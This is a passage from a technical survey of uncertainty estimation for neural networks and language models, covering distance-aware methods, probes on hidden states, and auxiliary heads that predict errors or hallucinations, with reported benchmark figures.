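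Many networks, including transformers, consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. Suppose the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between those inputs, with $\alpha$ below 1. Each block then scales that distance by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$, and these factors multiply from block to block. With 24 blocks and $\alpha = 0.1$, a distance could shrink to 8% of its original size or grow almost tenfold. The lower bound is very weak at $\alpha = 0.5$, where a distance could shrink by a factor of 17 million.

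Spectral normalization is the usual way to limit the corrections. After each training step, it estimates the largest singular value $\sigma_{\max}$ of each weight matrix and scales the matrix down if that value exceeds a chosen bound $c$. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) writes the rule as

$$M \leftarrow M \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{c}{\sigma_{\max}(M)}\Big)$$

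A strict bound lets each block change its input very little, so the network learns poorly. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a looser bound that preserves distances only approximately. *probly* sets $c$ to 6, which is too loose to guarantee the theorem's condition, so only experiments can show whether that setting helps. Even if it does, the benefit may not come from preserving distances. *A Ground-Truth Framework* notes that spectral normalization also regularizes the network.

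For language models, the larger problem is that this constraint has to apply while the backbone is being trained. Adding it to a finished model would change the model's outputs and require more training. It is also unclear which distance to preserve. Liu and colleagues say that distances between sentences should reflect meaning, but a bound on the layers preserves distances between input vectors. "Which village has the older church?" and "Which village has the newer church?" differ in meaning but only by one word, while a paraphrase of either might share almost no words with it.

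### Fitting densities after training

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2021) keeps spectral normalization but drops the Gaussian process. The method trains an ordinary softmax classifier, then fits a Gaussian to each class by computing the mean and covariance of its final features. The weighted sum of these Gaussians is a density $q(h)$ that is low where there were few training examples. The method uses this density to measure epistemic uncertainty and the softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

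An experiment with handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, illustrates the different roles of softmax entropy and feature density. Softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, but for pictures of clothing, which the network was not trained on, it ranged from low to high. Feature density separated the clothing from the digits when the network had residual connections and spectral normalization. In two older designs without them, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

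The simpler method also did better than SNGP on photographs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for spotting pictures of house numbers was 0.979, against 0.940 for SNGP, 0.944 for plain softmax entropy and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. On a harder test with photographs of other objects, the simpler method scored 0.913, SNGP 0.911, softmax entropy 0.894 and the ensemble 0.921. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, says that SNGP matches ensembles, but here SNGP scored below the ensemble on both tests. The survey also says that SNGP misses the uncertainty that shows up as differences between separately trained networks.

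These image results are now mostly of historical interest, and researchers have applied only parts of the approach to language. Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT and report that it beat other single-model methods at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) measures distance to a set of learned prototypes. It includes a test on unfamiliar text but leaves large language models to future work. Neither study involves a model that writes free text.

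Fitting one Gaussian per class also suits next-token prediction poorly, because the classes are tokens. A state that precedes "the" could come from text on almost any topic, so its closeness to the average state before "the" would be weak evidence that the model knows the subject.

### The Similarity-Distance-Magnitude activation

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces softmax with a function that also depends on nearby training examples. He tested it on the language models Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) and Mixtral 8x7B (47 billion), in tasks with two possible answers. A small trainable network, the adaptor, compresses the frozen language model's final hidden states into 1,000 numbers and computes a new logit $z_i$ for each answer. The rest of the calculation has four steps.

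1. **Similarity.** Sort the training examples by their distance from the new input in the compressed space. Starting from the nearest, count how many in a row the model classified correctly with the same answer it now predicts, and stop at the first exception. This count is $q$.
2. **Distance.** Measure the distance to the nearest training example. Then find the share of examples in a separate calibration set that were further than this from their own nearest training example. Do this for each class, and call the lowest share $d$.
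3. **Magnitude.** Take the logits, as softmax does.
4. **Combination.** Compute the probability of each answer as

$$p_i = \frac{(2+q)^{d z_i}}{\sum_j (2+q)^{d z_j}}$$

This is softmax with a separate temperature for each input, equal to $1/(d \ln(2+q))$. For two answers with logits of 2 and 0, ordinary softmax gives the first 88%. The new function gives different results depending on the neighbors:

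| Situation | $q$ | $d$ | Probability of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to many correctly classified examples | 98 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Close, but the nearest example doesn't match | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Many matching neighbors, but unusually far away | 98 | 0.1 | 72% |
| Further away than any calibration example | any | 0 | 50% |

The count $q$ reflects the model's errors on nearby training examples, which a Gaussian-process variance does not. If the model is right on only 60% of the training examples in some region, the variance there can still be close to zero. But $q$ would stay low, because a run of correct neighbors would average only about 1.5 examples before the first error.

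The adaptor trains on a log loss with base $2+q$. It starts from ordinary softmax, then recomputes $q$ and $d$ for every training example after each pass through the data. After training, the system uses the calibration set to search for a region where answers are at least 95% accurate, both for each true label and for each predicted label. It withholds any answer outside this region, and withholds all answers if it finds no such region.

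The table shows Phi-3.5's accuracy on the inputs it answered, with the share of all inputs answered in brackets. The first column uses the model's own output head with a 95% cutoff, and the second uses a similar adaptor with ordinary softmax and the same cutoff.

| Test | Own output head | Adaptor with softmax | Schmaltz's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, as in training | 93% (98%) | 99% (84%) | 99% (68%) |
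| Social media posts | 78% (96%) | 85% (10%) | 100% (under 2%) |
| True or false statements | 84% (97%) | 87% (41%) | 100% (12%) |

The adaptor for the first two rows learned to judge sentiment only from movie reviews, so the posts differed from its training data. The third row comes from 245 statements that a language model wrote, whereas the training statements came mostly from templates.

The method was much more reliable than softmax on the unfamiliar tests, but it did so by withholding nearly everything. Phi-3.5's own head judged about three-quarters of the social media posts correctly, so most of the withheld posts were ones the model could handle. The method let through about 30 of the true or false statements, all of them true. With Mixtral, it withheld every statement at the 95% target. When Schmaltz lowered the target to 94%, the method answered 19% of them and got 96% of those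 right.

A Bayesian last layer, which estimates the uncertainty in the output weights, came close in one case. With Mixtral on the social media posts, it answered 12% of them with 96% accuracy, while Schmaltz's method answered 2% with 95% accuracy. But it was right on only 79% of the posts it labeled negative, so it missed the target for that group.

At run time, the system needs the compressed state, label and prediction of every training example, and distances and thresholds from a labelled calibration set. This is easy with 18,000 movie reviews. For next-token prediction, each token of the training text would be an example, so a trillion tokens at 1,000 numbers each would mean storing and searching a quadrillion numbers. In an earlier paper, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025), Schmaltz proposes a more practical way to build the function into a language model.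 During fine-tuning, the model learns to verify whether its own response followed the instructions, which is again a choice between two labels.

### The path a state takes through the layers

Two studies from 2026 look for simpler geometric signs of error that require no stored training set. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) suggest that two answers can end in similar final states after very different computations. In each layer, the feed-forward part adds a vector $m_\ell$ to the hidden state. The running sums of these vectors form a path, and the team describes this path with eleven numbers per layer. (Two of them are always equal, so there are really ten.)

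One of the eleven, coherence, is the straight-line distance covered so far divided by the length of the path:

$$\frac{\|\sum_{k \le \ell} m_k\|}{\sum_{k \le \ell} \|m_k\|}$$

If the first two updates were (3, 0) and (0, 4), the path would have length 7 and end 5 from its start, so its coherence would be 5/7, or about 0.71. If the second update exactly reversed the first, the coherence would be 0. Other features record how large each update is, whether it points the same way as the one before, and whether it points toward the final position. A sparse linear classifier, which gives most features a weight of zero, combines these features with the model's highest answer probability to predict errors.

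The experiments covered nine chat models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. The measure was AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It is computed by withholding answers one at a time, least confident first, and averaging the error rates of the remaining answers after each step. A lower AURC is better.

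The classifier beat the highest answer probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question set. The gain was largest where the probability did worst. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a broad exam, AURC fell from 50.5% to 28.7%. On CosmosQA, a reading test where the baseline was already good, no model improved by as much as one point.

The second baseline, which the team called the "ceiling", was a larger network trained on the full hidden states from every layer. The path features matched or beat it in 24 of the 45 cases. But in the five models with up to 14 billion parameters, the full states did better in at least 18 of 25 cases, sometimes by a lot. For Llama-3.1-8B on a test of choosing accurate summaries, AURC was 42.2% for the answer probability, 21.1% for the path features and 13.0% for the full states. So most of the path features' successes came from the four largest models. The ceiling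 network may have overfitted there, because those models supply hundreds of thousands of numbers per question and it had only 6,500 questions to learn from.

The path features are easier to interpret, though their meaning changes with the task. In Qwen2.5-14B, errors on summaries were associated with large updates near the end of the network, while errors on the reading test were associated with sideways movement around the middle. Each classifier was specific to one model and one question set. In preliminary tests on question sets left out of training, the classifiers only sometimes outperformed the answer probability.

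### Correctness in a few dimensions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, asked how much of the hidden state is needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They ran eleven models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (14 billion), on TruthfulQA questions paired with prewritten correct and incorrect answers, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then used the answers' labels to find the few directions most closely related to correctness.

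A classifier restricted to these directions did best with two to eight of them. In GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.76 with three directions and 0.62 with 32. In the largest model, it was 0.95 with two and 0.94 with 32. The decline means that extra directions hurt a classifier trained on limited data, but it does not show that they contain no signal. A probe on all 768 coordinates of GPT-2's state reached 0.80, so three directions did not capture all of the signal.

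Within the small space, a very simple rule was enough. Let $\mu_c$ be the average state for correct answers and $\mu_i$ the average for incorrect ones. The confidence in a state $x$ is

$$\frac{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|}}{e^{-\|x-\mu_c\|} + e^{-\|x-\mu_i\|}}$$

This rule came within 0.02 of a trained linear probe's AUROC, and 25 labeled examples gave 90% of the AUROC that GPT-2 reached with all the data. It needs only two centers, while the geometric margin of Liang and colleagues requires one for every learned fact.

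Hidden states had a clear advantage over the model's own output only on questions that invited popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA. On that set, asking the model whether an answer was true and using the probability of "True" gave an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.64 across the four models compared, while probes on the hidden states reached 0.80 to 0.94. On three more ordinary question sets, the probability of "True" from Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, and the two-center rule had 0.91 to 0.97.

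The directions also differed between question sets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary sets. On a fourth set, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost at right angles. Training on several sets together raised the AUROC on a set left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models.

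To test whether the direction affects behavior, Cho and colleagues added it to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B as the model answered. Pushing one way raised the error rate from 56% to 61%, pushing the other way lowered it to 52%, and random directions had almost no effect. But the detection results all come from answers the model did not write. A deployed detector has to work on the model's own answers, and Cho and colleagues leave that test to future work.

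### Familiar questions, wrong answers

The main objection to using distance as a measure of uncertainty is that a model can be wrong about familiar inputs and right about unfamiliar ones. For example, a model that has often read the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia may repeat it when asked. The same model may correctly add 48,317 + 20,592 without ever having seen that sum. Most long prompts are new as a whole, and a useful model handles many of them well.

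Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this point in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They attached Gaussian-process variance heads to SmolVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions. They kept the model frozen, did not use spectral normalization, and fitted the heads using only the hidden states for the model's training demonstrations.

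Across ten household tasks, the better head's average uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the failure rate. An ensemble of two models did about the same, at 0.75, but took up to 50 times as long to score a situation. Counting the training demonstrations for each task gave a higher correlation, 0.82, which suggests that the heads had mostly detected which tasks the model had been trained on.

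Within a single task, where the count is the same for every starting position, the two heads predicted failure with AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.57, compared with 0.55 for the ensemble. Chance limits how high any score could be, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position.

The heads were also sensitive to wording. In a separate test, they distinguished heavily paraphrased instructions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.99 or higher, although the robot's task had not changed. In a chatbot, this sensitivity would cause many false alarms because users phrase the same question in many ways. Labels showing which answers were right can correct for this, as in Schmaltz's count of correct neighbors, but the head then learns to predict errors in addition to measuring distance.

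## Auxiliary heads that read internal states

An auxiliary head is a small extra network that reads a model's internal states and outputs an uncertainty score alongside the ordinary text. It learns from labelled examples what uncertainty looks like inside the model, whereas a distance score relies on a guess about this. Its designer has to decide which internal states it reads, what labels it learns from, and whether its training may change the backbone.

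### The "I know" head

The idea goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained a head to predict, before a model had written anything, whether the model would answer a question correctly. They called the head's output P(IK), for "probability that I know".

To make labels, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and compared them with the reference answer. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They trained the head with log loss, a proper scoring rule, so it learns to predict the share of sampled answers that are right. The head reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question, and they trained the whole model along with it.

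The table gives the AUROC of the largest version (52 billion parameters) for separating questions the model usually gets right from the rest. One version of the head was trained on trivia alone, and the other on the first four tasks in the table.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
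| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Grade-school math | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The trivia-trained head ranked arithmetic questions well but did much worse on the other new tasks. On the last-word task, it gave low scores to nearly everything. Training the head on more tasks helped even with the math problems, which were in neither version's training data.

The head also responded to information in the prompt, though its training had not covered this. P(IK) was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

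A head like this could be detecting what the model knows, or only which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different pretraining text. On the 650 questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 46% for A and 41% for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 41% for A and 48% for B. Each head has some information about its own model, but a difference of 5 to 7 points is small when one model is right and the other wrong. The team also trained heads on each backbone to predict each model's success. Heads on the two backbones predicted A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. The head on B's backbone predicted B's success better than the head on A's did, with AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.846.

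The label has its own weakness, because a model can have a high share of right answers without knowing the answer. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out to the team that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time by picking at random. Like a stated confidence, P(IK) can't distinguish the coin toss from the village churches.

### What the head reads

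P(IK) cannot judge individual answers, because the head reads the model's internal state before there is an answer. If 20 of 30 sampled answers are right, all 30 get the same score of 67%. A head that reads the state during or after the answer could in principle tell the 20 right answers from the 10 wrong ones. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) looks for a confidence signal at the first token after the answer. It controls for the share of right answers among 20 samples, to check that the signal adds information beyond how often the model answers the question correctly.

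Some models already come with heads that read hidden states. *Gaokerena* (Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues, 2026) presents two small Persian medical models with heads that predict confidence from hidden states alone. But a hidden state has thousands of coordinates, and many of them reflect the subject of the text, so a head with few training examples can easily learn little more than which subjects the model tends to get wrong.

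#### Attention weights and token probabilities

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, left out the hidden states for this reason. Their uncertainty head scores individual claims within a longer answer. In their example, a model writes that Madonna won 20 Grammy Awards and a Golden Globe, and the head assigns uncertainty scores of 0.91 to the false Grammy claim and 0.31 to the Golden Globe claim.

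For each token, the uncertainty head receives attention weights and the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Mistral 7B computes about a thousand sets of these weights per token, one for each attention head in each layer. The uncertainty head uses only the weights on the last one to five tokens.

A linear layer compresses this list of numbers, $F(t)$ for token $t$, and adds a learned vector $E$ if the token belongs to the claim $C$ that the head is judging:

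$$x_t = \mathrm{FC}\big(F(t)\big) + E \cdot \mathbf{1}(t \in C)$$

A small transformer with one or two layers then reads the sequence of vectors $x_t$ and produces a new vector $g_t$ for each token, which takes the surrounding tokens into account. The head averages these over the claim, and a two-layer classifier turns the average into the probability that the claim is false:

$$u_C = \sigma\Big(\mathrm{MLP}\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} g_t\Big)\Big)$$

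The language model stays frozen, so the text it generates doesn't change. The head has about 10 million parameters and adds about 5% to the running time, not counting the separate step of splitting the answer into claims.

The team trained the head on biographies written by Mistral 7B and tested it on eight topics. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the share of flagged claims that are false, averaged over cutoffs that catch increasing shares of the false claims. A perfect score is 1, and random flagging gives a score equal to the share of all claims that are false.

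| Topic | Random | Best score that needs no labels | Small network on hidden states | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
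| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

The random score differs between rows, so a more useful comparison is how much of the gap between random and perfect each method closes. The uncertainty head closed 52% of it on biographies and between 25% and 41% on the other topics, so it works on new topics but noticeably less well. Adding the other topics to the training data, always leaving out the one being tested, improved the scores by 0.02 at most.

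Changing the language hurt performance less than changing the topic. For Gemma 2 9B, the team trained a head on English biographies and tested it on biographies in four languages. The raw scores were 0.46 in English, 0.58 in Russian, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.46 in German. The Russian score was high mostly because a third of the Russian claims were false. The head closed a similar share of the gap between random and perfect scores in each language, at 37%, 37%, 43% and 36% respectively. The network that read hidden states closed 24% of the gap in English but only 14% in Chinese.

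In a direct comparison of inputs on held-out biographies, the head scored 0.64 with attention weights and probabilities, 0.58 with hidden states alone, and 0.59 with all three. Heads that read hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while those that read attention were sometimes still improving after ten. The training set came from only 3,300 prompts, so hidden states might do better with more labels. The attention input could also be smaller, since most attention heads had almost no correlation with errors and the 128 most useful ones gave nearly the full score.

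#### Variation across layers and tokens

Another way to avoid overfitting is to reduce the hidden states to a few numbers before passing them to the head. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) use three numbers per token in their method, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), described in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*. They assume that uncertainty shows in how much a token's hidden state varies from layer to layer.

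One of the three numbers is the ordinary entropy of the next-token distribution. Another, the circular variance, measures how much the hidden state's direction varies. With $\hat h^\ell$ as the state at layer $\ell$ scaled to length 1, and layers numbered from 0 to $L$, it is

$$1 - \left\| \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \hat h^\ell \right\|$$

The circular variance is 0 if the state points the same way at every layer, and would be 0.29 if there were just two layers with states at right angles. The last number, the log determinant of the states' covariance matrix, measures the volume the states spread over, so it also responds to changes in their length. Neither measure of spread depends on the order of the layers, unlike the path features of Eusebi and colleagues.

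A small transformer then reads the three numbers for every token in order and outputs one score for the answer. Keeping the order matters because an error may show at a single token. In the sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the log determinant settles after the first few tokens and then spikes at the incorrect word "Portugal" (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde). An average over the sentence would hide most of that spike.

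Averaged over seven question sets for Llama-3.1-8B, SIVR's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for entropy and 0.73 for a small network that read hidden states directly. The gain varied a lot. On TriviaQA, SIVR scored 0.89 and entropy 0.79. On MMLU, where entropy was no better than guessing, SIVR scored 0.64 with this model but only 0.51 with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Srey and colleagues also report that SIVR needs less training data than competing methods and transfers better to new question sets, as one would hope from a head with so few inputs.

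### What the head learns from

Unlike trivia questions, biographies don't come with reference answers, so someone has to label their claims. Shelmanov and colleagues had GPT-4o split each answer into claims and mark each one as supported, unsupported, or too general to check. This cost about $100 per language model, and the labels were about 90% accurate in most languages and 83% in German.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use Claude 4 Sonnet to label names, dates, citations and similar details. The model searches the web for each one, and anything it can't confirm counts as a hallucination. To check the labels, the team planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia. The procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct details. A head trained and tested on such labels learns some of the same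 mistakes, and the test then counts them as correct.

Labels like these mark whether a statement is true, so a head can learn to predict them without information about the model that wrote it. Obeso and colleagues showed this by having five models read text that the other models had written. Each model's head detected errors in that text nearly as well as the writing model's own head did, with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04. All the heads did worse on text from larger models, presumably because the reading model lacked some of the relevant facts. The heads seem to work largely by checking the text against the reading model's knowledge. This is no drawback for catching errors, but it makes their accuracy weak evidence that the writing model internally represented its own uncertainty.

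Heads that read attention and probabilities depend more on which model wrote their training text. When Shelmanov and colleagues trained a head for Gemma on text written by Mistral, its performance dropped substantially, though it still beat the scores that need no labels. Obeso and colleagues tested a head that reads the hidden states of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and it lost at most 0.02 when its training text came from Llama. The difference may arise because processing another model's text changes a model's attention and probabilities more than it changes what its hidden states encode about the facts.

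#### Labels from a larger model

None of these labels separates missing knowledge from real variety in the possible next words. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz and colleagues try to separate them by training a probe on a small model's hidden states to predict whether a much larger model is confident about the same token. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model that knows geography should be confident, but after "Vänern is" it should be uncertain because many words are acceptable.

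Such a probe could easily score well by reading only the small model's own entropy, since the two models tend to be uncertain in the same places. To prevent this, the team used only tokens where the small model's entropy lay in a narrow range, such as 2 to 3 bits. They kept those where the large model's entropy was either close to zero or in the same range, and dropped those in between. They also balanced the two groups by the preceding token, so that the probe couldn't rely on cues such as a full stop, which many different tokens can follow.

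With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 30B as the large one, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. Entropy was bound to do badly within such a narrow range, so the team also retrained the small model's output head to imitate the large model's predictions. The entropy of the retrained head, a stronger baseline, reached 0.63. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia articles, but it scored 0.88 on text from question-and-answer forums, 0.82 on code and 0.79 on multilingual parliamentary proceedings. It worked best on states from the middle layers.

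Carmichael found almost no remaining signal in Pythia 1.4B, but a linear probe on that model predicted the confidence of Pythia 12B with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for entropy and 0.75 for the retrained output head. So the smaller model's hidden states still carry information about what can be known, even if they add little to predictions of its loss. The probe transferred less well than LLaMA's, with an AUROC of 0.67 on code.

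These figures come from an easier task than a deployed head would face. Adding back the tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain lowered accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B from about 85% to about 75%. The two groups are also not equally common in real text.

The labels also treat facts that neither model has learned as inherently random. The probe therefore learns to classify obscure facts as unknowable, even though these are the cases where a warning would be most useful. A better large model reduces the problem, but the label can only indicate whether a model of that size would have learned the answer.

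Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels or large model. They give the small model a prompt completed with one of its own candidate tokens, followed by a new-document marker and the prompt again. A model that lacks the fact should tend to copy the completion it has just seen, while one that has learned that many words could follow should not. Johnson and colleagues' method also lets a model see an answer before giving its own, but it requires special training. In LLaMA 7B, the lowest entropy across the candidates predicted LLaMA 30B's confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. The method failed in the Pythia models, and without a document marker it was no better than ordinary entropy.

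#### A second output matrix

Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, approach variety from the other side. They want a score that stays high when several words would do. Softmax can't provide one, because its probabilities have to sum to one. Their head is a second output matrix of the same size as the first, which reads the same final hidden state and turns each token's logit into a separate probability:

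$$p(v) = \sigma\big((W' h + b)_v\big)$$

In principle, "cup" and "glass" can now both score 95% after "She poured the milk into the". The language model stays frozen and generates text as before.

Replacing softmax isn't enough, because each training sentence still contains only one next word. The loss rewards a high score for the actual next token $y$ and low scores for a set $N$ of about ten other tokens:

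$$-\ln p(y) - \sum_{v \in N} \ln\big(1 - p(v)\big)$$

Suppose a token comes next in a share $f$ of similar contexts and appears in $N$ an average of $n$ times per context. The loss is then lowest when the token's score is $f/(f+n)$. If "glass" comes next 24% of the time and appears in $N$ the other 76%, its best score is 24%, as with softmax. If it never appears in $N$, its best score is 100%. Dinh and Niehues therefore exclude from $N$ any token that clearly stands out in the original softmax distribution, reasoning that such tokens are probably valid alternatives.

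That theory fails when the model is guessing. If it gives each of the two villages a probability of 49%, both stand out, so training never counts either as wrong in that context and pushes both scores toward 100%. The rule thus handles a guess between two answers the same way as a context where both words are acceptable. A high score means that the word is plausible under the model, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned the answer.

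The head works well for translation, where most of the spread comes from wording. When Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, translated English into German, the correlation between its scores and translation quality was 0.15 with softmax and 0.47 with the new head. Adding up the softmax probabilities of the tokens that stand out gave 0.41 without any training, so most of the improvement was available from the original output.

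The results for question answering are harder to interpret. Dinh and Niehues multiplied the token scores to get a probability for the whole answer and measured its log loss. With the new head, the loss fell from 9.4 to 1.7 on TruthfulQA and from 12.8 to 0.64 on grade-school math. The original losses are high because a product of many softmax probabilities is close to zero even for a good answer. A constant forecast of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, much better than the new head's loss on TruthfulQA and only slightly worse on math.

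### Whether the head's training reaches the backbone

A head and a language model can train together on a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda L_{\text{head}}$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $L_{\text{head}}$ is the head's prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If $\theta$ stands for the backbone's weights and $h$ for the hidden state that the head reads, the backbone's gradient is

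$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{LM}}}{\partial \theta} + \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{head}}}{\partial h}\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

A stop-gradient, which epinets also use, removes the last term, so the backbone learns only from text and the head adjusts to whatever hidden states result. Freezing the backbone removes both terms. Either way, the head can't make the text worse, but it also can't preserve a signal that the backbone is losing.

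In the toy model with a three-word vocabulary, the second coordinate recorded whether the model had learned a fact, and the output head's gradient on that coordinate could never exceed 0.01. Suppose an auxiliary head applies a logistic function to the same coordinate, with a weight of 1. If it predicts 50% and the correct label is 1, its gradient there is 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the last term of the combined loss contributes 0.05, five times the output head's maximum. The combined loss can therefore strengthen the signal while hardly changing the next-token probabilities.

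The coordinates in real backbones aren't so neatly separated, and training for one purpose can interfere with another. Liang and colleagues' correctness head did worse when trained together with an adapter than when it read frozen states. Kadavath and colleagues updated their whole model when training the "I know" head, in effect turning a copy of the model into a specialized classifier.

All the heads in this section were added to models after pretraining. Nobody has yet shown that a combined loss during pretraining would have kept the signal that Carmichael saw fade. Dinh and Niehues suggest that their output matrix might also help more if it were included from the start, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

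#### Adapters with a penalty

Obeso and colleagues trained a linear head that reads each token's hidden state about 95% of the way through the layers. They compared training the head alone on a frozen backbone with training it alongside LoRA adapters in all the layers before it.

A label may cover more text than the error does. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the error may be only in the last token. The head's loss therefore starts by counting every token's score in a labelled phrase and gradually shifts to counting only the highest. After the shift, the head has to give a high score to just one token in a false phrase, but it must still score every token in a true phrase low.

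The table gives AUROC for two chat models.

| Test | 8B: entropy | 8B: linear head | 8B: with adapters | 70B: entropy | 70B: linear head | 70B: with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Competition math | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

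Most of the advantage over entropy in long answers came from the linear head, which leaves the model unchanged. The adapters added another 0.03 to 0.04. For the smaller model on TriviaQA, however, plain entropy beat the linear head. The TriviaQA figures are inflated for every method, because the team kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

The adapters change the hidden states that the output head reads as well, so they change the model's text. To limit this, the team added a second term to the loss:

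$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{head}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{reg}}$$

In most experiments $L_{\text{reg}}$ was the next-token loss with $\lambda = 0.01$, which gives the combined loss from above with a weight of 99 on the head. This regularizer didn't control the changes to the model well, and a larger $\lambda$ sometimes moved the model further from the original, apparently because the model overfitted the training text.

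Penalizing the change directly worked better, with $L_{\text{reg}}$ set to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adapted model's next-token distribution and the original's. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the 8-billion-parameter model's average divergence was only 0.005, and its AUROC on long factual answers was 0.890, slightly below the 0.894 in the table. A judge model preferred its responses to the original's 53% of the time, so its writing quality had not suffered. These results suggest that a backbone can be adapted to make its errors easier to detect without changing its output much.

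With very little regularization, some adapted models began to express uncertainty in their text more often. The team reports this only as an anecdote, but it would be worth following up because the head's loss doesn't reward it. Getting the models to put the signal into words on purpose was harder. When the team asked them whether a sentence from a long answer contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68, and fine-tuning adapters to answer "yes" or "no" barely helped.

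Even with a better score, using it to decide when to abstain involves a difficult tradeoff between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones. On SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues stopped the 70-billion-parameter model and had it abstain whenever a token's score passed 0.5. The share of questions it tried to answer fell from 76% to 19%, and its accuracy on those rose from 28% to 50%. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to under 10%, but right answers also fell, from 21% to under 10%. The team does not yet consider the method reliable enough for production.

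#### Separate heads for separate kinds of uncertainty

A stop-gradient can also protect one head's labels from another part of the model. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, use two heads with no shared weights on a frozen text encoder. Their system first predicts labelled concepts, such as whether a review is positive about the food, and then bases its final answer on those concepts. If $p$ is the predicted probability of a concept and $c$ is 1 when the concept applies and 0 when it doesn't, the main parts of the two losses are

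$$\big(e - \mathrm{sg}\,|p - c|\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (a - H)^2$$

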